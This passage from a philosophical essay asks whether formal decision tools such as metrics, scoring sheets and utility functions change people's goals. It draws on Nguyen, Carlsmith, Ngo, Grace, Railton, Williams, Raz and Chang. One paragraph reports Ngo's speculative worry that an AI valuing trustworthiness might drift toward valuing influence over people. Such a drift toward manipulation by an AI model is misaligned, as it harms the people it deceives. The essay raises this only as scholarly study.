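He thinks better metrics would not solve the problem, because institutions need their metrics to be rigid. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only locals could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres without knowing anything about the soil. But the acre leaves out what a farming family most needs to know. Grades have a similar history. Written comments can address what a future nurse or a future journalist needs from a course, but an admissions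 officer can't sort them in a spreadsheet.

Nguyen supports the claim about fit with examples rather than measurements. The best example is his own career. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls that he went into philosophy to ask about the meaning of life, but learned in graduate school to care about journal and department rankings and began writing technical papers that bored him. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. Eventually he asked himself why he had given up better-paid careers to write papers he hated. This looks like a real change of goal, and one he regretted by his original standards. But boredom also led him to abandon the new goal, which suggests that people can still notice a poor fit after a metric has come to dominate their reasoning.

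### Chosen metrics, borrowed values and weak wills

Many people buy a Fitbit knowing that it will change what motivates them. Nguyen argues that their consent does not make the new goal suit them any better. He compares it to agreeing to a phone's licence terms, which the user can only accept or reject as a whole. Someone who adopts a step count has just as little say in how the device counts.

An unsigned and unpublished essay, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, argues on the point about consent that the owner of a Fitbit did reflect on her values when she bought it, much as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. The essay adds the condition that she should check from time to time whether her reasons still hold. Nguyen would call that controlled use, so his position on her case matches the essay's. The two could still differ on how many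 owners ever check, and neither gives figures.

Another objection is that everyone gets their values from parents, friends and culture, so metrics can't be bad just because they come from outside. Nguyen agrees, and objects only to values that people take over and never adapt. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she did. But a monk who lives by his order's written rule, exactly as he received it, also seems to meet all three conditions for value capture, and many people would say that submitting to the rule is what makes his life good. Nguyen can accept this case, because he denies that capture is always wrong. But then failing to adapt a value is only a drawback, which the benefits may outweigh.

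The most developed criticism of this view concerns weakness of will. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends gamification, the use of points and levels outside games, because it makes dull tasks fun. Nguyen accepted in his 2020 book on games that it works well when the goal is already fairly simple, as in learning a language. Ridge (2021) goes further in *The Value of Value Capture* and argues that a simplified value can improve a person's life even when it is false.

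His example is a woman who would ideally drink in moderation but is at high risk of alcoholism. Each glass seems worth drinking, but the habit could ruin her. To use invented figures, suppose a glass gives her 1 unit of pleasure and alcoholism would take away 1,000. If a single glass adds a 0.05% chance of alcoholism, its expected loss is 0.5 units, so she drinks it. A hundred glasses give her 100 units of pleasure. If the small risks merely added up, the total chance would be about 5% and the expected loss about 50, so she would still gain overall. But if regular drinking raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is 200, which she overlooks by judging each glass as if it were the only one.

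A woman trying to stay sober would do better to believe that a drink is never worth the risk. An app that counts her sober days to the minute and rewards milestones might help her keep that belief. Ridge says the belief is wrong in the sense that it is inaccurate, but right in the sense that her life goes better if she holds it. He accuses Nguyen of assuming that "wrong values" in the first sense are also wrong in the second.

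*Value Capture* came out after Ridge's paper and does not answer it directly. Nguyen's position is compatible with Ridge's argument, since Nguyen says that capture gives up a good fit for efficiency and that this is sometimes worth doing. It is less clear that Ridge has described capture. His drinker has acquired a false belief about what is good for her, but she may still want what she wanted before, including her health and her family. She may also use the app knowing why she needs a strict rule, which would be controlled use. Ridge also warns that strict rules can backfire. Some evidence suggests that people who believe one drink means disaster binge after a single lapse.

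### Scores that people can walk away from

In *The Score*, published in January 2026, Nguyen asks why scores are enjoyable in games and oppressive elsewhere. Rothfeld (2026), in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, notes that the systems that let players invent and improvise in board games tend to stifle people in institutions. Nguyen's answer, according to Henderson in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, is that games have boundaries. Nguyen and his wife play ruthless board games after their children are in bed and stay on good terms, but people can't put away a credit score at the end of the evening as they can a game.

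If this is right, a clear numerical goal is not enough to change what people want, and much depends on whether they can stop pursuing it. Henderson doubts that games are so separate from the rest of life. He once played a card about dead parents in a game of offensive jokes and hurt a friend whose mother had just died. The story shows that a game can cause harm beyond the game, but it doesn't show that the players kept pursuing the game's goals after it ended.

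The book also introduces the term "objectivity laundering" for hiding a value judgement behind a number. For example, people often treat weight as a measure of health, although a swimmer and a rock climber may need different bodies, and some people would accept a shorter life if it were a better one. Someone who adopts a target weight has accepted a judgement about what kind of body and life they should want, perhaps without noticing.

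Nguyen recommends a remedy he calls value federalism, in which people share precise targets where coordination matters a great deal, as with carbon emissions and vaccination, and settle their values in fitness, music or family life locally or for themselves. Henderson reports that Nguyen rejects abandoning metrics and the institutions that depend on them, partly because Nguyen's chronic illness makes him reliant on those institutions. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Nguyen on how an individual might stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

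### A utility function of one's own

Many formal decision procedures are not institutional metrics. When Ellen assigns her own utilities to her own outcomes, nobody has given her a ready-made value, so her case does not meet Nguyen's second condition and is not value capture as he defines it.

Nguyen also discusses a related case, value swamping, in which people help write the shared goal that comes to dominate their reasoning. He helped draw up targets for defending the humanities at his university, including a 5% increase in faculty posts. He would have liked to include creativity and a wider range of intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked either over the years. Nobody imposed the targets, but they still left out much of what he valued because many people had to use them. Ellen's sheet has no outside author and no large group of users, so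 if job A bores her, she can change the weights that evening. She can even include a criterion that no institution could apply, like Nguyen's own policy of exercising until he gets a warm, cheerful feeling.

The psychological part of his argument still applies to her. Her total is as clear as a step count, she may trust it for the same poor reasons, and she may enjoy having a definite goal so much that she stops asking what the numbers were for. Anything without a column is as easy for her to overlook as the opera was for John and Shelley. She may also have filled some columns with other people's measures, such as a school's league position to represent her children's education, and she has no control over how those are calculated.

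Her freedom to revise the sheet protects her only if she uses it. Suppose she takes job A and is unhappy there. If she reconsiders the weights as a result, the sheet is still a proxy under her control. If she instead concludes from the 6.4 that the job must suit her, she is in much the same position as the academic who judges her work by citations, even though she chose every weight herself.

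## The view that making goals consistent rewrites them

Ellen chose her own weights, so no institution handed her a ready-made value. Some philosophers and AI researchers give reasons to think that a formal procedure could still change what she wants. A utility function can represent her preferences only if they are complete and free of cycles, but people's preferences often have gaps and cycles. To fill the gaps and break the cycles, she has to form new preferences and reverse some old ones. In the process, she may also replace many of her values with a few simpler ones.

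### Repairing a cycle

Omohundro's traveller could break her cycle of three cities by reversing any one of her preferences. If she is only choosing where to spend a weekend, it hardly matters which. In two 2023 essays about why anyone should do systematic ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a cycle with more at stake.

The cycle concerns three possible worlds, described here with invented figures. World A contains 1,000 people with wonderful lives, at 100 units of welfare each. World A+ contains the same people at 101 each, plus a million barely happy lizards at 1 each. World Z has as many inhabitants as A+, all at 2. A+ seems better than A because everyone in A gains and the extra lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+ because welfare is more equal and the total is higher, at about 2 million units instead of 1.1 million. Yet A seems better than Z because nobody in Z has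 a wonderful life.

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order, best first | What she overrules |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | A, Z, A+ | Her wish to help everyone and add happy lives |
| Z over A+ | A+, A, Z | Her wish for more welfare, more equally shared |
| A over Z | Z, A+, A | Her attachment to wonderful lives |

The consistency rules allow all three orders. Carlsmith argues that some part of the person cared about each preference, so she gives up something that matters to her whichever order she adopts.

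The usual argument for making goals consistent, even if doing so changes them, is the money pump. In a money pump, a person with cyclic preferences among three options pays for a series of trades that leaves her with the option she started with. Carlsmith used to find this argument persuasive and now finds it weaker. Someone who foresees the trades can choose one option and stick to a plan for getting it. She may still lose money when she doesn't know what she will be offered next, but such losses seem rare. He imagines her estimating them and deciding that they matter less than giving up one of her values. If she wants more money or influence, practising public speaking might help her more than making her preferences consistent.

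Another of Carlsmith's examples makes a stronger case for consistency. Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so she should choose the first lottery. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so by the same reasoning she should choose the second. Carlsmith expects anyone who tries to apply cyclic preferences to all her decisions to run into many such contradictions. Leaving a cycle alone therefore causes problems even if nobody takes her money.

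He also distinguishes cycles from outright contradictions. Nobody can give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to her friends, so a person who drops one of these policies loses nothing she could have had. But people can and do have cyclic preferences, and removing a cycle means giving up a preference they really held.

Even then, her goals may not change. A person who settles on the order A+, A, Z may still want equality for its own sake and favour it in other decisions. Carlsmith says he felt a muted sadness when he accepted that he could not keep all the principles behind the cycle, which suggests that he still cared about what he was giving up. But he also says he now likes the principle behind preferring Z to A+ less than he used to. That could be a change of goal, although he describes it as noticing something about his reactions that he had missed.

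### Filling a gap

A person may also have no preference where a procedure needs one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She might prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, an extra £100 a year in the new country would make her prefer to move. If she has what the paper calls a preferential gap, she still has no preference after the extra money is offered.

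Suppose she fills in a scoring sheet, giving staying 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving 1 for freedom and 9 for security. With equal weights, staying wins by 5.5 to 5.0. If she weights freedom at 0.4 and security at 0.6, moving wins by 5.8 to 4.8. Ellen could check her weights against years of decisions about overtime, but someone who has never had to trade political freedom for security has no such record. Any weights she writes down will give her a ranking she did not have before.

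Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may have such gaps. Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue that she may not. In an argument of this kind, a foreign firm offers her a job at £50,000. She has no preference between taking it and staying at home, and turns it down. The firm then offers her the same job at £45,000. She has no preference between that and staying either, and accepts. She ends up with a worse version of the job she refused, although neither choice went against her preferences.

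Thornley replies that she can avoid this by refusing any offer she likes less than one she has already turned down. Petersen developed the reply into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Thornley and Petersen. They add that, according to many decision theorists, rational preferences need not be complete as long as a person could extend them into a complete and consistent ranking. The dispute is partly about whether an earlier refusal should affect a later choice. Under Thornley's rule, she turns down the £45,000 job if she has already refused £50,000, but she may accept it if it is the first offer she gets.

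If Thornley and Petersen are right, she can leave the gap open without being irrational, and she fills it only because the scoring sheet won't work otherwise. This need not matter for narrow decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people are usually willing to trade their values against one another in a particular context, even if they would refuse to in general. An engineer comparing two bridges can put a price on a year's delay without deciding what her time is worth everywhere else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI systems that act on a complete ranking of careers or societies, and so steer people towards outcomes they have not yet formed preferences about. They also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete.

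Filling a gap in someone's preferences adds a preference but does not obviously change a goal. The emigrant wanted both freedom and security for their own sake before she used the sheet, and she may still want both afterwards. If she uses a weight of 0.5 once and forgets it, only her choice has changed. If she starts to vote and advise her children as though freedom and security mattered equally, she has a lasting new view of their relative worth, but it has not replaced an old one because she had none.

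### Replacing many values with a few

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a more sweeping change, in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this systematisation to physicists learning to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Physicists have to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, and people who simplify their values similarly have to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values they already have.

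Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. He says utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, a value that covers many of those intuitions. This gives them clear answers where their intuitions did not, but they also have to accept conclusions that seem wrong to most people. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In less drastic examples, someone who worries about many separate harms to nature may come to see herself as an environmentalist, and a child who loves winning games may grow up to want large achievements.

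Systematisation can turn a goal into a means. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. This is a goal change in the strict sense, and it should show up in many parts of the person's life, wherever a lie would do more good than harm.

Ngo expects people to systematise their goals less outside morality. People rarely feel the need to systematise their taste in food, for instance. A donor who compares charities by expected value may therefore be more likely to change goals in this way than Ellen is when she compares jobs. Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which someone who wants to do good in general gradually comes to care mainly about one cause.

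He accepts that his account is very speculative, and much of it is about AI. He worries, for example, that an AI that values appearing trustworthy and having emotional connections with people might come to value influence over them instead. His evidence about humans is mostly familiar examples. One reader suggests that people learned to systematise from science and then applied the habit to their values. The reader mentions the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that educated Westerners are more inclined than working-class people to ground moral judgements in harm. This fits the idea that people can learn the habit, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

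### Why the simpler value might not stay a means

Another reader raised the main objection to Ngo. Suppose a woman values honesty, kindness and fairness, and discovers that concern for welfare explains most of what she thinks about all three. She has no reason to start caring about welfare instead. At most, she might use it as a proxy when she has to decide quickly, and check from time to time that it still serves her original values. For welfare to replace them, she would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to outweigh all three, and it is unclear why she would have one.

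The critic thinks that people whose values do become simpler have usually forgotten what the simpler value was for. Someone who likes Bob and Alice and often has to think about large groups may start to reason in terms of liking people in general. This saves effort, but if she does it for long enough, she may forget that it began as a shortcut, which is a mistake an ideal agent would never make.

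Ngo replies that the old values were often too poorly defined to keep as they were. Before Darwin, people could see that organisms suited their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was mixed with theology. Darwin's theory changed the idea itself. Similarly, someone with a rule against lying may not know exactly what counts as a lie, or what to do when the rule conflicts with another. She might think it right to pull a lever that sends a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others, and wrong to push someone onto the track to save them, while also believing that it makes no moral difference whether she uses a lever or her hands. She can keep all these judgements and have no answer in many cases, or she can adopt a simpler value that gives her answers and accept that her old values may change a great deal.

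The critic points out that people with conflicting rules hesitate but still choose, as if they were maximising the sum of two utility functions, u₁ + u₂. Ngo thinks this misdescribes people who live by rules, because the rules include no weights for settling conflicts between them.

Another participant suggests that a person can instead settle such conflicts by going with her gut feeling about which rule matters more in the situation, and remembering the case as an exception. Chess players do something similar as they improve, and their rules become more detailed and full of exceptions. If people can resolve moral conflicts this way too, the need to resolve them explains why values change, but not why they become simpler. But a formal procedure makes simplification more likely, because a scoring sheet has room for a few criteria but not hundreds of exceptions.

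Ngo claims that agents will systematise their values to the extent that they want simplicity or clear preferences across a wide range of situations. He concedes that forgetting probably explains part of the change in humans. The two explanations lead to different predictions about someone who has become a utilitarian. If she has forgotten why she cared about welfare, reminding her of her old commitment to honesty should bring it back. If she has systematised her values, she will remember the commitment but no longer think it made sense.

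### Grace's argument that inconsistency is wasteful

Even someone who doesn't care about simplicity may have a practical reason to become more consistent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents with inconsistent preferences tend to waste resources, which puts pressure on them to change. Her main question is whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals, but she also uses companies and couples as examples. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its core business the next.

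Grace describes three ways that pressure toward consistency could act on an agent. The agent may notice the waste caused by its inconsistent goals and reform itself, its makers may select for consistency, or more consistent agents may outcompete it. A charity that promotes the grants officers with the most consistent scores would be an example of the second.

Whether an agent's actual preferences conflict is what matters, and this may not be visible from outside. Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple have a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

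She expects most repairs to leave an agent much as it was, only less conflicted. Suppose it is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It will probably come to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, and it is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. If people's goals change in the same way, formal procedures would mostly make those goals more precise.

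But the ball example allows a compromise, since any price between ten and fifteen is close to what the agent already wanted. The cycle of A, A+ and Z doesn't, because each way of removing it overrides a different preference and ranks a different world best. Grace's prediction therefore fits Ellen's uncertainty about whether to give pay a weight of 0.57 or 0.60 better than it fits a conflict between deeply held values.

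Grace concedes in a footnote that there may be no well-defined right way to repair inconsistent preferences, and that an inconsistent creature may have no reason of its own to want to repair them. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, yet many still violate independence in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. However, the first kind of pressure works only on agents that notice their inconsistencies, care about them and can do something about them. People who write their preferences down will notice more inconsistencies, so a formal procedure could strengthen a pressure that is otherwise weak.

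### Revision as finding out or deciding

Many philosophers regard this kind of revision as a normal part of thinking about what matters. The political philosopher John Rawls called its end point reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person reaches it by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they agree, in the light of relevant arguments and theories. Suppose she believes lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to save a life. She can add an exception to the principle or change her mind about the case.

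She has no formula for deciding which to do. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that she chooses whatever seems most plausible to her on reflection each time. In a passage quoted in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls says that someone may change his judgements to fit an appealing theory even when it "does not fit his existing judgments exactly". She may also acquire new beliefs. An older Stanford entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that the process can help people decide what to do when they had not been sure at all, and that their conclusion may change again as they think of new considerations.

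On this view, someone who repairs a cycle or fills a gap may be working out what she stands for. This partly answers the complaint that the choice of repair is arbitrary. All three orders satisfy the consistency rules, but she can have her own reasons for choosing one. She might decide, for example, that she had preferred A+ to A only because she hadn't thought about what that preference would lead to. Someone who reverses whichever preference is easiest to change in her spreadsheet has not reasoned in this way, even though her preferences are just as consistent.

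Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics for the effective altruism movement, puts more weight on deciding. He defines a life goal as something a person wants for its own sake and has learned to optimise for. Someone with a life goal tries to protect it from change, pursues it in every part of her life and looks for more efficient ways to achieve it. A doctor may care deeply about saving lives at her hospital but never ask how she could save more elsewhere. Gloor would say she has a life plan rather than a life goal, and he thinks life plans mostly serve people's needs, such as status or curiosity.

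Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they decide whether to go skiing at the weekend. They imagine each option and keep redescribing it until one feels right. Someone who settles on skiing starts to see staying warm at home as lazy and boring, while someone who settles on staying home starts to see the trip as a cold day of queues. Whether the desire for comfort is a weakness or something the person really values is not fixed in advance, and depends partly on how she comes to see herself. He also argues that aims such as doing good impartially have several defensible interpretations, so people must use their judgement to choose one.

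Gloor's account makes the change look less like a loss, because the person chooses it and can find meaning in it. But it also supports the claim that optimising can change what people want. In his view, a life goal eventually becomes independent of the needs that led someone to adopt it, and pursuing the goal can alienate the person from those needs. He also warns that redescribing options helps people rationalise. If someone adjusted her view of herself until a new goal felt right, that feeling is weak evidence that she had wanted it all along.

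### A simple description with nothing to fit

Carlsmith asks why a person should want a simple description of her values. If there were objective moral truths, simplicity might help her find them, as it helps scientists choose between theories. If there are none, she could just do whatever seems right in each case. A description that fit all her judgements would be very complicated, like a crooked curve drawn through every data point. A statistician would reject such a curve as a poor guide to the truth, but that objection doesn't apply if there is no moral truth to find.

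One argument for systematising is that general principles help in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith finds this only partly satisfying, because someone who goes with her gut will often have an intuition about those situations too, and where she doesn't, she can wait until the case arises. Another argument is that some people like their values to be consistent. But then consistency is one preference among others, and it is hard to see why it should outweigh her concern about suffering or her love of her friends. Carlsmith takes more seriously the objection that slaveholders could also have said they were going with their gut. But if there are no moral truths, the objection still needs an explanation of what makes a policy wrong and why systematising would correct it.

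In his second essay, Carlsmith defends systematic ethics on different grounds. Someone who decides case by case cannot see what her decisions add up to, so she can't tell whether she approves of it. A man who declares that all men are equal and keeps slaves is mistaken about what he stands for, and comparing his principles with his conduct can reveal the mistake. Some of Carlsmith's friends used to be strict utilitarians and now have a looser mixture of values. He generally likes this change but thinks they have lost some self-knowledge. He doesn't want people to simplify themselves to avoid that loss, and writes, "This isn't about forcing yourself into a spreadsheet." His friends' change also suggests that systematisation can be reversed.

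His example of a pork chop shows that describing your reactions accurately can be very different from making a decision. A woman is horrified to hear about a dog that spends months in a cramped crate. She then remembers that farmers keep pigs in similar conditions, and finds that she doesn't much care. She wonders whether she only likes animals with soft fur, but the thought of a hippo in a crate horrifies her too. Eventually she finds a description that fits all her reactions: she cares about the animals her culture treats as important.

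She still has to decide whether to eat the pork chop. She may conclude that the dog's suffering upset her and that the pig's suffering matters just as much, even though this fits her past reactions less well. Carlsmith thinks her choice would then help make it true that she cares about pigs. A procedure that derived her weights from her past reactions would have given pigs a weight close to zero, and if he is right, she would have been wrong to treat that number as settling what she values.

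## The view that the formula should judge decisions but not make them

Someone can accept a formula as the right test of her decisions without using it to make them. Many consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, take this position. They think a person who calculates all day will often do less good than one who acts from habit, loyalty or affection. Like the critics of formal procedures, they believe constant calculation can damage what people care about, but they respond by calculating less often while keeping the formula as the test of their decisions.

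### Standard and procedure

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguishes an account of what makes actions right from a method for choosing them. He discusses act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if no alternative would do more good. If V(a) is the good that action a would in fact do, the theory's standard is that a is right when V(a) ≥ V(b) for every alternative b. Someone can accept this standard without adopting the procedure of estimating V for each alternative and taking the action with the highest estimate.

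Critics had attacked act utilitarianism by showing how badly it works as a decision procedure. Bales reviews their arguments in a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). Someone who stops to compare the benefits of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. A person who has to calculate before every action also has to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. In an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, a Frenchman in wartime England reasons that using a little extra gas and electricity will keep him warm without affecting the war, but if everyone in England reasoned this way, England would lose.

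Bales replies that such arguments may discredit the procedure but do not show that the standard is false. If someone in a burning building stopped to calculate whether a jump from the first floor would kill him, he would die in the fire, yet nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. Bales admits he doesn't know how a utilitarian could identify the best action in every case. But a utilitarian can at least ask what has worked in similar situations, and she can use the standard to judge her rules of thumb by whether they lead to more right actions.

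Ellen could treat her scoring sheet the same way. She might believe that the better job is the one that would get the higher total if her scores were accurate, but that she is bad at guessing them. She could then choose by spending a day at each office and going with her impression.

### Hare's two levels and Parfit's self-effacing theories

The philosopher R. M. Hare built this distinction into his account of how people should think about morality. At the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, absorbed so deeply that they feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose which principles to absorb and to decide what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no selfish bias, who could do all its moral thinking at the critical level. People lack the time and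 information for that and tend to bend calculations in their own favour, so Hare thought they should do most of their moral thinking at the intuitive level. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups Hare with Peter Railton as defenders of the distinction between standard and procedure.

The standard can also apply to motives. Adams (1976) notes in *Motive Utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged motives good or bad only by their effects. On that view, even a constant desire to do the most good is a good motive only if its effects are good.

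Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He discusses theories whose aims people achieve less well when they try to achieve them, and calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should come to believe some other theory. Railton gives an extreme example in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). An all-knowing demon punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality, which rejects judging actions by results alone. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton and Parfit deny that this would refute a theory, since a standard can be correct even if believing it has terrible effects. Some philosophers reply that people must be able to teach a true moral theory openly without violating it. Railton thinks this begs the question,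 because it exempts teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences.

Anyone who took this advice would change her goals on purpose. She might start by wanting the best results overall and end up wanting to keep her word for its own sake, having forgotten why she began. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument that rational agents protect their goals, because the change is an improvement when judged by her original goals.

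### Juan and Linda

In one of Railton's main examples, a considerate husband named John is asked about his devotion to his wife, Anne. He says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. He adds that he feels great affection for her, so helping her is no burden. Railton thinks Anne could reasonably be hurt by this answer. John seems to view her, and even his own affection, from a distance, and to attend to her because doing so has good results. Railton calls this alienation, meaning an estrangement that involves some loss, whether or not anyone notices it.

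Juan is just as considerate, but when a friend asks why he does so much for his wife Linda, he says that he loves her. The friend presses him about needier people he could help. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. He also accepts that he can't always put his family first. He has thought about whether his marriage is defensible, but he doesn't need to repeat the argument each time he does something for Linda.

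Railton uses the two men to distinguish two forms of consequentialism. A subjective consequentialist thinks that whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which action would do the most good. An objective consequentialist thinks only that the right action is the one that would in fact do the most good. A sophisticated consequentialist, in Railton's terms, is committed to living by the objective standard but not to any particular way of deciding. His own version of the standard is a weighted sum of several goods, such as happiness, knowledge, autonomy and beauty, so it has the same form as a scoring sheet. He says his main arguments would also work with expected value.

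Juan's motives meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He does not usually act for the sake of doing right, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

He can meet this condition and still do the wrong thing. Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip. He knows he could do more good by sending the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that the trip is wrong by the objective standard. But if Juan were the sort of man who would send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime. As an invented example, suppose his devotion leads him to do 5 units less good than he could on each of ten such occasions, a loss of 50. If a less devoted Juan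 would do 200 units less good in the rest of his life, the devoted character is better by 150, even though it leads him to act wrongly ten times.

Railton uses the example of a competitive tennis player to show that someone can acquire a devotion because it will be useful. The player's obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to think less about his performance and more about the game. He works at this, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better. He would have given up the programme if his game hadn't improved, and he has no need to hide this from himself. His goal changed, but this isn't value drift, because he decided on the change.

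Railton's examples therefore count against the view that calculation doesn't change people's goals. He thinks John's readiness to calculate about everything keeps him and Anne from having something that John himself would value. The example of the tennis player shows how someone who asks how best to reach one goal can end up with a different one. But Railton invented both men, so the examples show only how such changes could happen, not how often they do.

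### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought that moral theories, including utilitarianism, leave too little room for personal attachments. In an essay in *Moral luck* (1981), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might justify his choice to save her with a principle that permits people to save their wives in such situations. Williams objects that if this principle is part of what moves the man, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

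In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) describes a similar disappointment. A patient is pleased when his friend Smith visits him in hospital, until Smith explains that he came because it was his duty. Stocker thinks people's motives should match their values, and that modern ethical theories make this impossible. Someone who acts for the reasons a theory gives will miss goods such as love and friendship. If she acts from love instead, her motives no longer match her account of what makes her actions right. He calls this mismatch "schizophrenia", meaning a division within a person, not the illness.

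Juan seems mildly alienated, since he acts from love but thinks his way of life needs a wider justification. Railton denies that this makes his love any less real. Loving someone for her own sake means, among other things, having reasons for acting that don't depend on any further aim. Those reasons need not outweigh all others. If they had to, nobody could love both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, because at most one could come first in a conflict.

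Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that Railton looks for the problem in the wrong place, because relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's motives. For example, two pairs of people may equally enjoy having lunch together, but if one pair would stop as soon as either person changed departments, they are probably colleagues rather than friends. Linda could therefore object to the terms on which Juan stays with her, however warm his motives are.

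Railton partly anticipated this. He says that ordinary commitments have conditions too, and that Juan's condition comes from his moral character, which may be part of why Linda is committed to him. This is a good answer if Juan would leave only when staying did serious harm, since few people would want a partner with no such limit. It is much weaker if he would leave whenever another life would do slightly more good. A commitment to leading the best life available seems to imply that he would, though Railton expects people to fall short of that commitment.

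Another defence, which *The Alienation Objection* calls the subsumption strategy, is that a utilitarian's motives can include concern for particular people. If John wants everyone to do well, he can want Anne to do well for her own sake. But he would want the same for every stranger, so Anne still wouldn't have the special place in his thinking that she hoped for.

### Whether a friend can have a price

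In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. He thinks that friendship and money are incommensurable because of what friendship is. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Being a friend consists partly in having certain attitudes to the friendship.
2. One of these is regarding the friendship as something that cannot be compared with money or exchanged for it.
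3. Someone who is ready to put a price on a friend lacks this attitude.
4. She is therefore not a friend.

None of these steps implies that she lost the attitude by working out a price. If she was always willing to sell, the calculation only revealed that she had never been a friend. To show that calculation changes people, Raz would need to add the premise that working out a price makes unwilling people willing to sell. That is a psychological claim, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "friend".

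People can also write down a price without being willing to accept it. Suppose a careers adviser asks Ellen to put a figure on moving away from her oldest friend, and she writes £40,000 to get the form finished. If someone then offers her £40,000 to end the friendship, she may be appalled. The third step doesn't apply to her, because she was never willing to sell. If she starts to consider such offers after years of filling in forms, the forms may have changed her attitude. But she may still want her friend to flourish for his own sake. On Raz's account, she would no longer be his friend, but she would have kept one of the goals that friendship involves.

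Ruth Chang disputes the second step. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, she imagines that a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end a close friendship. She argues that philosophers who call goods like friendship and money incommensurable have mistaken an emphatic kind of comparability for incommensurability. On this view, a friend could refuse the offer because she thinks the friendship is far more valuable than the money.

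If Chang is right, a utility function can describe a loyal friend, as long as it limits the value of money. If every extra pound had the same value, a large enough sum would outweigh any friendship. Suppose a friendship is worth 100 to Ellen and no amount of money is worth more than 90. She will refuse any sum offered to end the friendship, but she may still take a job abroad that carries a 10% risk of losing touch with her friend. If the extra pay is worth 20 to her, the job has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying. This seems close to how many loyal people behave. Raz could still object that someone who writes down 100 and 90 has made a comparison that a friend would not make.

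### Keeping the standard out of the motives

Railton thinks people can hold a standard without constantly thinking about it. A tightrope walker on the rope must not think about how important it is to concentrate. A self-conscious man behaves awkwardly at parties if he keeps wondering how to act, so he learns not to wonder. Both can know why they avoid these thoughts.

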